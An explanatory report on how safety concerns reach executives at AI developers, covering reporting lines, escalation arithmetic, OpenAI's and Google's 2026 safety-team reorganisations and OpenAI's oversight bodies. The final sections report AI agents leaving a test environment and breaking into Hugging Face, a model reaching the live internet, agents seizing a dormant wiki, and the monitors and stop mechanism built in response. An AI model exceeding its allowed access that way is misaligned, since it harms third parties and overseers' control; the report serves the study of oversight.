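# Independent safety review and escalation to executives when safety staff report to the people who build the product

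## Reporting lines, independent review and escalation: the basic ideas

Companies that build AI systems employ safety staff, whose main work is to find, test for or reduce the harm a system could do. Often those staff report to managers who are also responsible for the engineers building the product and for delivering it by a deadline. This arrangement raises questions that banks, car makers, aircraft makers and NASA have also faced: who is fit to check safety work, whom the checkers should report to, and how a disagreement reaches somebody with the power to stop a release. AI companies have few settled answers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. None of the companies had an established central function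 to coordinate its handling of risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the safety practices emerging at the leading developers often depart from established risk management and may undermine it.

### A failed test two days before release

In an invented case, a company is about to release an AI agent that works on a customer's computer and must access only the folders the customer has opened to it. Two days before the release, a safety engineer runs the last round of tests. The agent reads files outside those folders in 6 of 200 runs, and the company's limit is one such run. She sends a written report to her manager, who is responsible for the release date.

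The finding may go no further than him for three reasons. First, he may be unable to judge it and make an honest mistake. He came up through product engineering, so 194 clean runs out of 200 look to him like a good score, and he does not see that the six failures share a single cause, which any customer could trigger with an ordinary request. Second, he may see the problem but have reason to play it down, because his bonus and standing depend on the launch. He asks whether the test was realistic, wants it run again next week, and records the result as a known issue. Third, he may understand the finding and want to act on it, but have nobody to send it to. He cannot move the launch date himself, no rule names the person who can, and nobody is required to answer messages sent to the address for safety concerns.

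US bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for review by people with the competence, incentives and influence to change a decision. Each way of losing a safety finding involves a lack of one of these. According to the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), competence depends on technical knowledge, and incentives depend on pay, culture and separation from the people who develop what is being reviewed. Influence comes from explicit authority, stature in the organisation and support from higher up.

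Weak incentives are the hardest of these to see from outside, because a manager who plays down a result can nearly always give a technical reason and may believe it himself. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that the people who develop a model often also test it during training, and that their wish to build and deploy quickly may lead them, consciously or not, to discount worrying results. The Federal Reserve and OCC described much the same bias among bank staff who use financial models. These staff tend to question the parts of a model that affect their own measured performance or pay, and are less likely to question an outcome that favours them.

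The remedy for one missing condition does little for another, so it matters which one is missing. A course in safety testing will not help a manager who already understands the result but doesn't want to deal with it. Moving the engineer to a separate department removes his power over her, but if her new manager can't interpret the test either, the finding will still be lost. The same questions apply to the real cases in AI, aviation, spaceflight, banking and car safety: could the reviewers judge the work, did they stand to lose by answering honestly, and could they get anything done about what they found?

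### What a reporting line controls

A reporting line is the chain of managers who decide a person's work, pay, promotion and dismissal. In the example, the manager decides which tests the engineer runs, how many days she has for them, who reads her write-up and how she does in her year-end review. She knows this when she chooses between writing "exceeds the limit" and "some residual failures", so he can influence her wording without ordering her to keep quiet.

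It is common to call a safety team independent without saying of what, and at least four things could be meant.

- Independence of management means that nobody who answers for the release date sets the reviewer's pay, rating or tasks.
- With independence of budget, the money, staff and computing time for safety tests come from a source that product engineering cannot cut.
- A reviewer has independence of information when she can get at the model, the test logs and the people who built it without asking the product team's leave.
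- Independence of release decisions means that a reviewer's refusal holds whether or not the owner of the date agrees with it.

A company can grant any of these without the others. A safety department under its own vice-president may still have to ask product engineering for the final version of the model, and get it the evening before launch. An outside firm has no manager inside the company but may depend on the company's fees. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) takes its argument about funding from bank supervision, where a bank that paid its supervisor could stop paying after a decision it disliked. The paper proposes that AI companies have a team with an employee's access, funding from outside the company and the authority to halt a defined set of actions. It argues that a team with access alone would be an auditor, whose findings come after the training run is over.

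### Review, escalation and the power to stop

Independent review is an examination of safety work by people who neither did it nor answer to those who did. The person or body that carries it out is called an assessor, who is internal if employed by the company and external otherwise. If a colleague from the next team reran the engineer's tests, and both teams answered to the owner of the release date, the company would have an internal second opinion but not an independent review. An external assessor may also lack independence, since the company may choose the assessor, pay the bill and decide what the assessor sees. For that reason, some researchers classify auditors by whether the developer contracts them. Schuett observes that under their definition, an outside organisation that a developer commissions to test a model counts as an internal auditor. He also distinguishes internal audit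 in the loose sense, which is any check by a company's own people, from the internal audit function of corporate governance, which is a team that reports to the board of directors and examines how the company manages risk.

An escalation path is the set route by which an unresolved safety concern reaches people with more authority. To be useful, it has to be in place before a dispute begins. *Who Can Say No?* again uses the bank supervisor as its model. The supervisor starts with a question, then issues a warning and then an order, so everyone knows the next step in advance. For the engineer, the path might give her manager four hours to answer in writing, after which the finding goes to a named executive and the release waits until that executive replies. Without the time limit, a manager could win by delaying, since two days is not long.

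Stop authority is the recognised power to halt a training run, a test or a release. An engineer who may write to the chief executive has an escalation path, but she has stop authority only if the release halts when she says so. The default when nobody decides is also important, because an unanswered message favours release if the product ships unless somebody objects, but delays it if release requires a safety signature.

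These roles are usually described using the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. The first line is the people who make and deliver the product, and they stay responsible for its risks. The second line is risk specialists, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal auditors, who answer to the board, have free access to people and data, and examine whether the other two lines do their jobs. The engineer does second-line work in a first-line manager's team. The IIA permits this, since companies may combine the first two lines or separate them, but it adds that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting line. Schuett explains that the third line helps because part-time board members depend on what executives choose to tell them, and while a chief risk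 officer reports how large the risks are, the head of internal audit reports how far to trust that account. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the IIA revised the model in July 2026 but kept its core structure. AI companies have so far adopted little of this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes assurance in the field as largely confined to narrow technical areas. An auditor would probably not have helped with the failed test, because two days is too short for an audit. An audit would more likely find, some months later, that findings of this kind do not get past the first manager.

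### How often a warning arrives: an illustration

Some arithmetic with made-up figures shows how quickly a chain of reasonable people can lose a valid concern. Suppose three managers stand between the engineer and the executive who can stop the release, and each passes on a valid concern with probability 0.8.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three managers, each passing on 80% of valid concerns | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 51% reach the executive |
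| The first manager lacks safety skill and passes on half | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 32% reach the executive |
| The company adds a separate channel that works half the time | 1 − (0.68 × 0.5) | 66% reach the executive |
| The executive acts on 70% of what arrives | 0.66 × 0.7 | 46% lead to action |

So even with four managers whose conduct is fair to good, and a backup channel, more than half of the valid concerns produce no result. The 0.68 in the third row is the share of concerns that the managers lose, and the new channel recovers half of that share.

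That last step holds only if the two routes fail independently, and the result depends on this assumption more than on any other. In a real company they may well fail together. The staff who run the channel may ask the manager for his view and accept it, or judge the finding by the same faulty test. The engineer may also fear the consequences of using either route. If the failures overlap as much as these figures allow, every concern that gets up the reporting line would also have got through the channel. In that case, 50% of concerns reach the executive and 35% lead to action. A channel that ends at the same vice-president as the reporting line is likely to come close to this worst case.

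The managers' failures may also be correlated with each other. This raises the share of concerns that arrive, whereas correlation between a chain and its backup lowers it. If the three managers who each pass on 80% of concerns always judged alike, any concern that got past the first would get past all of them, and 80% would arrive instead of 51%.

The executive's 70% applies to every concern, whichever route it took. Raising it to 90% lifts the final figure from 46% to 59%, while bringing the first manager up to the standard of the others lifts it only to 53%. The calculation also assumes that the engineer speaks up every time. If she raised only three concerns in four, the 46% would fall to 35%. Schuett lists reasons why insiders stay silent, including loyalty and fear of retaliation, and suggests internal audit as a contact point for them because it does not answer to management.

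The table leaves out false alarms. Suppose staff raise 100 concerns in a year, 10 of them valid. The unskilled first manager cannot tell valid concerns from unfounded ones, so he passes on half of the unfounded ones too. The two managers above him each pass on 30% of the unfounded concerns that reach them. Through the reporting line alone, the executive gets about 3 valid concerns and 4 false alarms. If a separate channel also forwards half of all concerns regardless of merit, the executive gets about 7 valid concerns and 47 false alarms. An executive who finds that only one report in eight is valid is unlikely to keep acting on 70% of the valid ones. If that rate drops below 34%, fewer valid concerns lead to action than before the channel existed. Each needless halt also delays a product that people may want and leaves the executive less patient with the next warning. A separate channel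 therefore needs somebody competent to sort the concerns it receives, which brings back the problem of skill that the channel was partly meant to avoid.

### Safety staff inside engineering, or apart from it

People who want safety staff inside engineering give two reasons. The first is that safety staff can find faults during planning, rather than in a test two days before release. If the engineer had sat in the planning meetings six months earlier, she could have asked for the folder limits to be built into the operating system's permissions, outside the agent's control, and the test might not have failed. The second is that people who work beside the builders know which logs are unreliable, which component somebody rewrote in a hurry and which odd result comes from the test rig. A reviewer from another department has to be told these things, and may not know what to ask.

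Bank regulators accept part of this. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that accompanied the joint guidance, says that developers and users may be the best people to do some of the checking, provided that an independent party critically reviews their work and does further checks of its own. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 replacement for that guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, says that the quality of a review depends on its rigour and effectiveness rather than on the organisation chart, but it still names clashing incentives between reporting lines as a conflict to watch for. Having a safety department may also lead engineers to think of safety as that department's job, which is presumably why the three lines model leaves responsibility for the risk with the people who build the product.

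The problem with integration is that the same person sets the engineer's pay and the release date. This can put pressure on the engineer even if nobody mentions it, and the pressure is strongest when the most is at stake. Schuett applies this to the promises in safety frameworks to pause when safeguards fall short. A pause would be so damaging to a developer that everyone involved has a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. A less obvious problem is that safety staff who attend the builders' meetings come to share their assumptions and test for what the team already thinks is likely to go wrong. Their errors then overlap with the builders' errors, as when a backup channel fails along with the main one.

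Separating reviewers from product teams can also cause problems. Product teams can be slow to share information with reviewers they regard as police, and a reviewer who arrives late and knows little is easy to overrule. Schuett argues for internal audit but concedes that it adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice. In *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a briefing for boards and senior managers, the IIA warns against interpreting independence as complete isolation, because risks are harder to detect when departments don't share information.

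Part of the dispute goes away if safety work and the judgement of that work are treated as separate jobs. Safety staff inside engineering can shape the design and run the tests, while people with a different reporting line decide whether the results are good enough for release. This requires two sets of experts with nearly the same knowledge, and a company may struggle to find even one. The rest of the dispute is mostly factual. It depends on how much a competent outsider misses and how much a deadline affects an insider's judgement, and the answers may differ between industries.

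## OpenAI and Google in 2026: moving safety staff closer to model builders, and further away

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under an executive who already ran part of its research. Google told about 90 people who assess AI risks that they would leave Google DeepMind, which builds its Gemini models, for the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Both companies said the change would help safety staff influence models and products. Most public information about the moves comes from leaked memos, unnamed employees and company statements, and nearly all of it dates from the first few weeks.

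### OpenAI puts safety under research

In July 2026, the week OpenAI released GPT-5.6, Maxwell Zeff of Wired reported that the company's safety teams were getting a new boss. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had told staff he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote to staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and the head of alignment, which is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Her title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint.

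Chen wrote in his memo that the reason for the change was that OpenAI was training and releasing models more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever before. In a statement to Wired, he said safety staff should work closely with the people developing the most advanced models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The argument has some force. Suppose a set of safety tests takes two weeks to run and interpret. The company can fit the tests in at the end of a six-month release cycle, but they take up a third of a six-week cycle. Safety staff who first see the model at the end of the shorter cycle must either delay the release or cut the tests short, a choice they can avoid by joining at the start.

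According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, critics object that a safety team inside research has less independence than a separate one, and less leverage to delay or block a product. If research and safety compete for the same people, computing time or days before a release, Glaese can settle the conflict without telling anyone above her, because she is responsible for both. If the two had separate heads, those executives would have to take the conflict to somebody more senior. Short release cycles, which Chen gave as a reason for integrating the teams, make this problem worse because they leave less time to argue and make each delay more conspicuous.

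### Earlier safety teams at OpenAI

OpenAI had reorganised its safety work several times before. In 2023 it announced the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power, which, on paper, other researchers could not take. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and moved the remaining members into its wider research groups (Fortune, 2024). Leike said publicly when he resigned that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

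A second team, AGI Readiness, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.) A third, Mission Alignment, lasted from September 2024 until early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's purpose as promoting the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. OpenAI transferred the team's seven employees to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and then left OpenAI in July 2026, after nine years of safety research there.

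The closed teams did different jobs, though journalists often present the closures as a single pattern. Superalignment did long-term research, and Mission Alignment, which The Next Web calls its successor, seems from Platformer's description to have had little to do with testing models. Closing either team did not necessarily weaken the checks on a release. Those checks were closer to the work of the Preparedness team and of Heidecke's safety systems group, which covered tests for dangerous capabilities. In 2025 OpenAI also put safety governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, a spokesperson told Obsolete (*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*).

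A change in the chief executive's role may have mattered more for the reporting line. In March 2026 Palazzolo and Efrati wrote in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model* that Sam Altman had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. By July the safety teams reported to him through the research organisation.

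### What a reporting line through research changes

OpenAI's arrangement differs from the invented case of the failed test, where the engineer's manager was responsible for the release date. Chen runs research. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, runs the product teams and in July also took over the strategy for selling the products, as Zeff reported. The executive responsible for delivering ChatGPT to customers therefore does not set Jain's pay or tasks.

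Research managers also have deadlines, and the faster training that Chen described in his memo is his own department's work. How much a safety finding affects them depends on the remedy. Suppose testers find that a model gives dangerous advice on one subject. If the company can deal with this by blocking requests on that subject, the finding mostly affects the product teams, who have to ship a more limited product, and the research managers have little reason to play it down. If the only remedy is to retrain the model or halt a training run, the research managers who judge the finding also lose time because of it, much like the manager in the invented case. Reporting through research therefore protects safety staff better from pressure over a product's launch than from pressure over the training schedule.

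This arrangement looks strong on competence. Glaese led alignment before she took over safety, so she is unlikely to mistake six serious failures in 200 runs for a good score. Safety staff should also find it easier to get early versions of a model and question the people who trained it if both groups belong to the same organisation. This depends on how the teams work day to day, and *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) relays a Wired report that the alignment teams for the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation in August.

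The company was also losing experienced people. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, Axios lists Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. One of Axios's unnamed sources called the wider executive departures an overdue removal of weak leaders. Even if that is fair, a new head of safety has to learn which past warnings proved right and what other departments promised, and reorganising the teams at the same time makes this harder.

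The effect on safety staff's influence depends on what they want to stop. Chen can presumably halt a training run in his own department, so a concern about training has to pass through fairly few people. A concern about a launch also involves Brockman's teams, and if he and Chen disagree, somebody above both of them has to decide. If the researcher who leads the work on biological risk under Jain raised a concern, it would pass through Jain, Glaese and Chen before reaching Altman, assuming that Chen reports to him. At the invented rate used earlier, 51% of valid concerns would reach Altman, compared with 80% if the head of safety reported to him directly. The Safety Advisory Group may provide another route, and real managers do not pass on warnings at a fixed rate, but each added manager is another person the researcher has to convince.

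### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, such as helping someone create a biological threat, and designed ways to contain the danger. The company still had a head of Preparedness in July, as Engadget noted in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. This was Dylan Scandinaro, hired in February from Anthropic, a rival developer.

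In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in separate teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, according to Engadget's summary, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business.

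OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which added the statement to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement. In both articles, the spokesperson calls Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim" from Chen's memo. When The Next Web added the denial on 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

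The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. The Next Web notes that nobody disputes that the work is divided by subject among senior staff in existing teams. It also reports that Scandinaro is staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, which the company's statement does not contradict. The two sides disagree about whether the people who do the work still form a team. Both could be describing the same arrangement, in which the leaders belong to different groups and have only Jain in common.

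This matters because some risks span more than one subject. If a model becomes good at finding flaws in software, the cybersecurity lead considers what a criminal could do with it, while the self-improvement lead considers whether the model could tamper with the computers used to train it. Each may conclude that the danger is just below the level that requires action, without seeing that the two findings together call for more caution. A central team would be responsible for combining the findings. According to OpenAI, that job falls to Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems. The Italian news agency Adnkronos understood the Financial Times to mean that no central, dedicated unit remained (*OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, "OpenAI dissolves the team that deals with rogue AIs").

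In the same article, The Next Web also makes a case for dividing the work. A central unit's warnings can go ignored, and its staff work at a distance from the models. Many computer security departments have moved their specialists closer to the builders for that reason. The Next Web also warns that decisions about critical risks now belong to people "inside the teams shipping the product". If OpenAI's statement is accurate, that description is too strong, because the risk leaders report through Jain to research, not to the product teams. They do face the pressures of the training schedule.

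The best available evidence about safety staff's influence is that OpenAI slowed the development of its next model in early August, after the reported break-up, because of the model's cyber capabilities. The company could evidently still hold back a model under the new arrangement. OpenAI had not said who made the decision, so it is unclear whether the risk leaders pushed for it or a more senior executive acted without them.

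### Google moves responsibility staff out of DeepMind

In late August 2026, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported, based on an internal email, that Google would move the AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs in early September (Shopifreaks, *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team*, 2026). The team tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as whether Gemini could help someone make a weapon. It also studied how people interact with chatbots and how those interactions affect them psychologically.

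Members of the team told managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini developers were building. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports their concern that without a close view of the developers' work, they might not know what to investigate. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that staff feared they would become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

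Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. It told the Journal in a statement that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their ability to inform the safety of models and products. The staff could gain from working near one another, as Google expected, and still lose something by working further from the developers, as they themselves expected.

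A stronger argument for the move, which the quoted statement does not make, is that if the responsibility team had stayed in DeepMind, its reporting line would have ended with an executive who answers for both the model and the product. That is closer to the invented case than OpenAI's arrangement is. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis handed the daily running of the laboratory to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Kavukcuoglu would oversee the development of the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app. Pichai wrote that the company had to continue to move fast, and DeepMind was under pressure to do so. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling of Google's DeepMind* (Nolan, 2026) describes a laboratory that had fallen behind schedule.

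The team's new managers don't have to meet a Gemini release date, but they have other company interests to protect. The global affairs division presents Google's position to governments. It might be telling lawmakers that chatbots don't need regulation just as the team finds that long conversations with a chatbot make some users more isolated. Publishing that finding would make the division's job harder, so someone there might want to soften the report or keep it inside the company.

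Some DeepMind staff who worked on safety rules already shared a manager with policy staff. According to Stanford's profile *Tom Lue*, Lue is DeepMind's vice president of frontier AI global affairs and oversees legal and public policy teams as well as frontier safety and governance. The 2026 move applied a similar arrangement to staff who test models and do research, and who depend more on access to the developers.

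### Google's earlier moves between the two

The staff who objected in 2026 made much the same case for staying that Google had made two years earlier for moving its Responsible AI teams closer to the developers. In April 2024, Pichai told employees in a note, *Building for our AI future*, that these teams were moving from Google Research to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He wrote that the move would create clearer responsibility and strengthen the exchange of information between models, products and users.

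Pichai also wrote in the 2024 note that other responsibility teams had recently moved to the central Trust and Safety team, where Google was investing more in testing. That team was then part of global affairs, according to Dave's Wired report *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024). Google was therefore moving some reviewers closer to the model builders and others into a central division. The 2026 decision extended centralization to people who had been covered by neither policy or had benefited from being moved closer to the model builders.

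Dave also reports a precedent for the worries of 2026. Google set up a group called Responsible Innovation in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The group reviewed projects against the company's AI principles and sometimes blocked them, stopping the release of image generators and voice software that people could have used to make deepfakes. In 2022 Google moved the group into the compliance unit of global affairs, saying this would centralise governance across its products. Some members feared that their work would shift from preventing harm to consumers towards protecting Google.

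The group continued its work after the move, carrying out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. A company report credits it with a decision to limit Bard's use of personal pronouns, so that users would be less likely to treat it as a person. Reviewers in global affairs could therefore still change a product, although the example is modest and comes from Google itself. The number of reviews does not show how often the group said no, or whether it did so less often after 2022.

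The group in global affairs, Google's best-known ethics reviewer, had limited authority in other ways. Most teams did not have to ask for its advice, whereas every project had to pass a privacy review. When Google merged its main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind in 2023, ethical review of the most advanced models, including Gemini, went to a council inside DeepMind rather than to this group. In January 2024 the group's founder, Jen Gennai, left her post, and Google split up the roughly 30 staff, moving 90% of them to Trust and Safety. A spokesman said this would strengthen their work, but some employees told Dave that they did not know who would handle future reviews under the AI principles.

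The comparison with the 2026 team is imperfect, because testing a model for biological risks requires more technical access than checking a project against written principles. The team kept its expertise when it moved, so its competence should not have fallen at once, but it may fall later if specialists prefer to work in a research laboratory, or if their new managers come from law and lobbying and cannot tell a serious result from a minor one. Access is the more immediate problem, because outside DeepMind the team needs the developers' cooperation to get early model versions and training records, unless Google gives it a firm right to them.

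The move may give the team more influence in disputes with DeepMind. DeepMind's leaders no longer manage the team, so they cannot order it to drop a matter, and someone above DeepMind would have to decide. This helps only if the team learns of a problem before the release and the leaders of global affairs are willing to take its side. Pichai wrote in 2024 that Google was standardising its launch requirements for features that use AI. If those requirements included a test result that the responsibility team had to approve, the team could hold up a release without relying on those leaders, wherever it sat in the company.

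## OpenAI: how warnings reached executives

OpenAI has a written procedure for taking safety findings from testers to the chief executive and, if necessary, the board. The July reorganisation changed who manages the testers, but the procedure does not depend on the reporting line. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how staff pass on warnings in practice. Failures can occur in detection (nobody notices a problem in time), escalation (staff notice it but can't get it to anyone with authority) or decision (the person with authority hears about it and makes the wrong choice).

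### The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive

The procedure comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI development. For each area, OpenAI defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. Models that reach the High level need adequate safeguards before release. Those that reach the Critical level also need them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

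The planned release of a model covered by the policy triggers a review. Staff send reports on what the model can do and how well the safeguards work to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or conclude that the safeguards are too weak and suggest others. Its recommendations are supposed to disrupt the company's plans as little as the risk allows.

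The chief executive or a person he designates makes the final decision. He can accept a risk that the SAG advised against, and he can decide before the group has reached a view, so it cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it, by withholding its recommendation. The chief executive or his designee also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs.

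The SAG therefore has no authority to stop a release, though it may still have influence. OpenAI promises to document the group's recommendations and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, without highly sensitive details. An executive who releases a model against the group's advice must therefore expect staff to find out. By the bank regulators' test of effective challenge, the group is probably weakest on incentives, because the person it advises appoints its members and some of them presumably run departments that a delay would hurt.

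One clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area of dangerous capability if another developer releases a model with comparable capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The chief executive would make that judgement while the competitor was already selling its product.

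The path is also narrow because OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The hypothetical agent that read files outside its permitted folders did far less harm than that. The engineer's finding would matter to the SAG mainly if the model had also reached the High level in one of the three areas, because OpenAI would then need evidence that the model stays under control.

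Any employee can also report a suspected breach of the policy under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, and the company promises to investigate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, sets a lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also describes an incident response plan, in which an employee's report is one of several ways an incident can come to light. The response team then decides how serious the incident is and which internal teams to notify.

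These rules assign duties to particular jobs, so a reorganisation can change who does them. The head of safety systems and the head of Preparedness are among those who may propose amendments to the governance framework. The changes of summer 2026 affected both jobs.

### The board's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee can review the chief executive's decisions and demand reports from him, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. In September 2024 Quartz listed four members: Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee and directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. People with careers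 outside OpenAI have less to lose from a late launch than its managers do, and Kolter at least could follow a technical argument about a model.

The committee began with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety and security practices. Its recommendations, which OpenAI published in *Update on safety and security practices*, included independent governance for safety and security. The committee also examined the criteria OpenAI had used to judge whether o1, its first reasoning model, was fit for launch, and the results of the safety tests.

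An earlier version of the policy made it easier for the committee's part-time directors to know when to ask questions. ETV Bharat quotes OpenAI's December 2023 announcement that the SAG would review all reports and send them "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors". Under the 2025 policy, the SAG sends its recommendations to the chief executive, while the committee gets "visibility into processes" and the right to require information. That right is useful only if the directors already suspect that something is wrong, whereas automatic reports would reach them even if an executive preferred otherwise.

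### What OpenAI added in November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages for a model: research, internal use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and it stays where it is until that review is complete. The 2025 policy focused mainly on release, except for models at or near the Critical level. The new account also puts a check between training a model and letting employees work with it, which matters because a model can cause harm before any customer has seen it.

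The account is less specific about who checks the reviewers. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group" (SAG) and overseen by the SSC. "May" allows a review without requiring one, and "with" suggests a discussion more than a judgement by a separate body. The sentence also doesn't identify who makes the determinations. Under the 2025 policy, by contrast, the SAG reviews every release within the policy's scope.

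The two texts may be compatible. There are now many more determinations than before, and OpenAI may want the SAG to review every major release but only some of the decisions made during training. If so, the new wording extends the group's role. But if the wording also covers releases, SAG review of them has gone from required to optional. OpenAI said in August that it planned to revise the Preparedness Framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, and the revised text should show which reading is right.

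In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI now argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The ideal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says that it is still writing the rules. Such a requirement would help testers by shifting the burden of proof from them to the people who want to continue training, who would have to show that it is safe.

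OpenAI announced a stopping mechanism called Control Room on 9 November, according to the list of posts on its *Safety* page. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI reveals a dangerous loss of control over a model"), reports that Control Room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. Research teams do not have to build their own off switch. Someone still has to notice the problem and be willing to give the instruction.

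### The attack on Hugging Face: a failure of detection

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage. In a statement reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window*, OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity itself.

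OpenAI therefore took about a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own test. During that week, the SAG and the board could do little about a danger nobody had traced to the company. Their chance to prevent the attack came earlier, when somebody decided how closely to watch the agents during the test.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring system in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. On those figures, a working alarm would have given the company more than a day to find somebody who could shut down the test, which is enough time even for a slow chain of managers.

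The replay was a fairly easy test of the new system because its designers knew what had happened. A better test came on 20 September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a network fault. The system flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a human responder was looking at the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家 reports. Detection had improved a great deal in two months, and this time the people who received the warning had the power to act on it and used that power.

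### Incidents that OpenAI knew about and did not report

In other cases OpenAI knew about a problem well before the public did. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a dormant German wiki site. OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Reuters made the episode public in early September. OpenAI said the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

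That explanation is reasonable if each incident is considered alone, since taking over an abandoned wiki does little damage. But the takeover was also a sign that OpenAI's agents would use other people's websites for their own purposes, and it came before the attack on Hugging Face. Disclosing it might have prompted outside researchers to ask how the company was containing its agents. The people who chose not to disclose it had the facts, so the failure was in their decision. It is less clear how senior they were, or whether they told the SAG.

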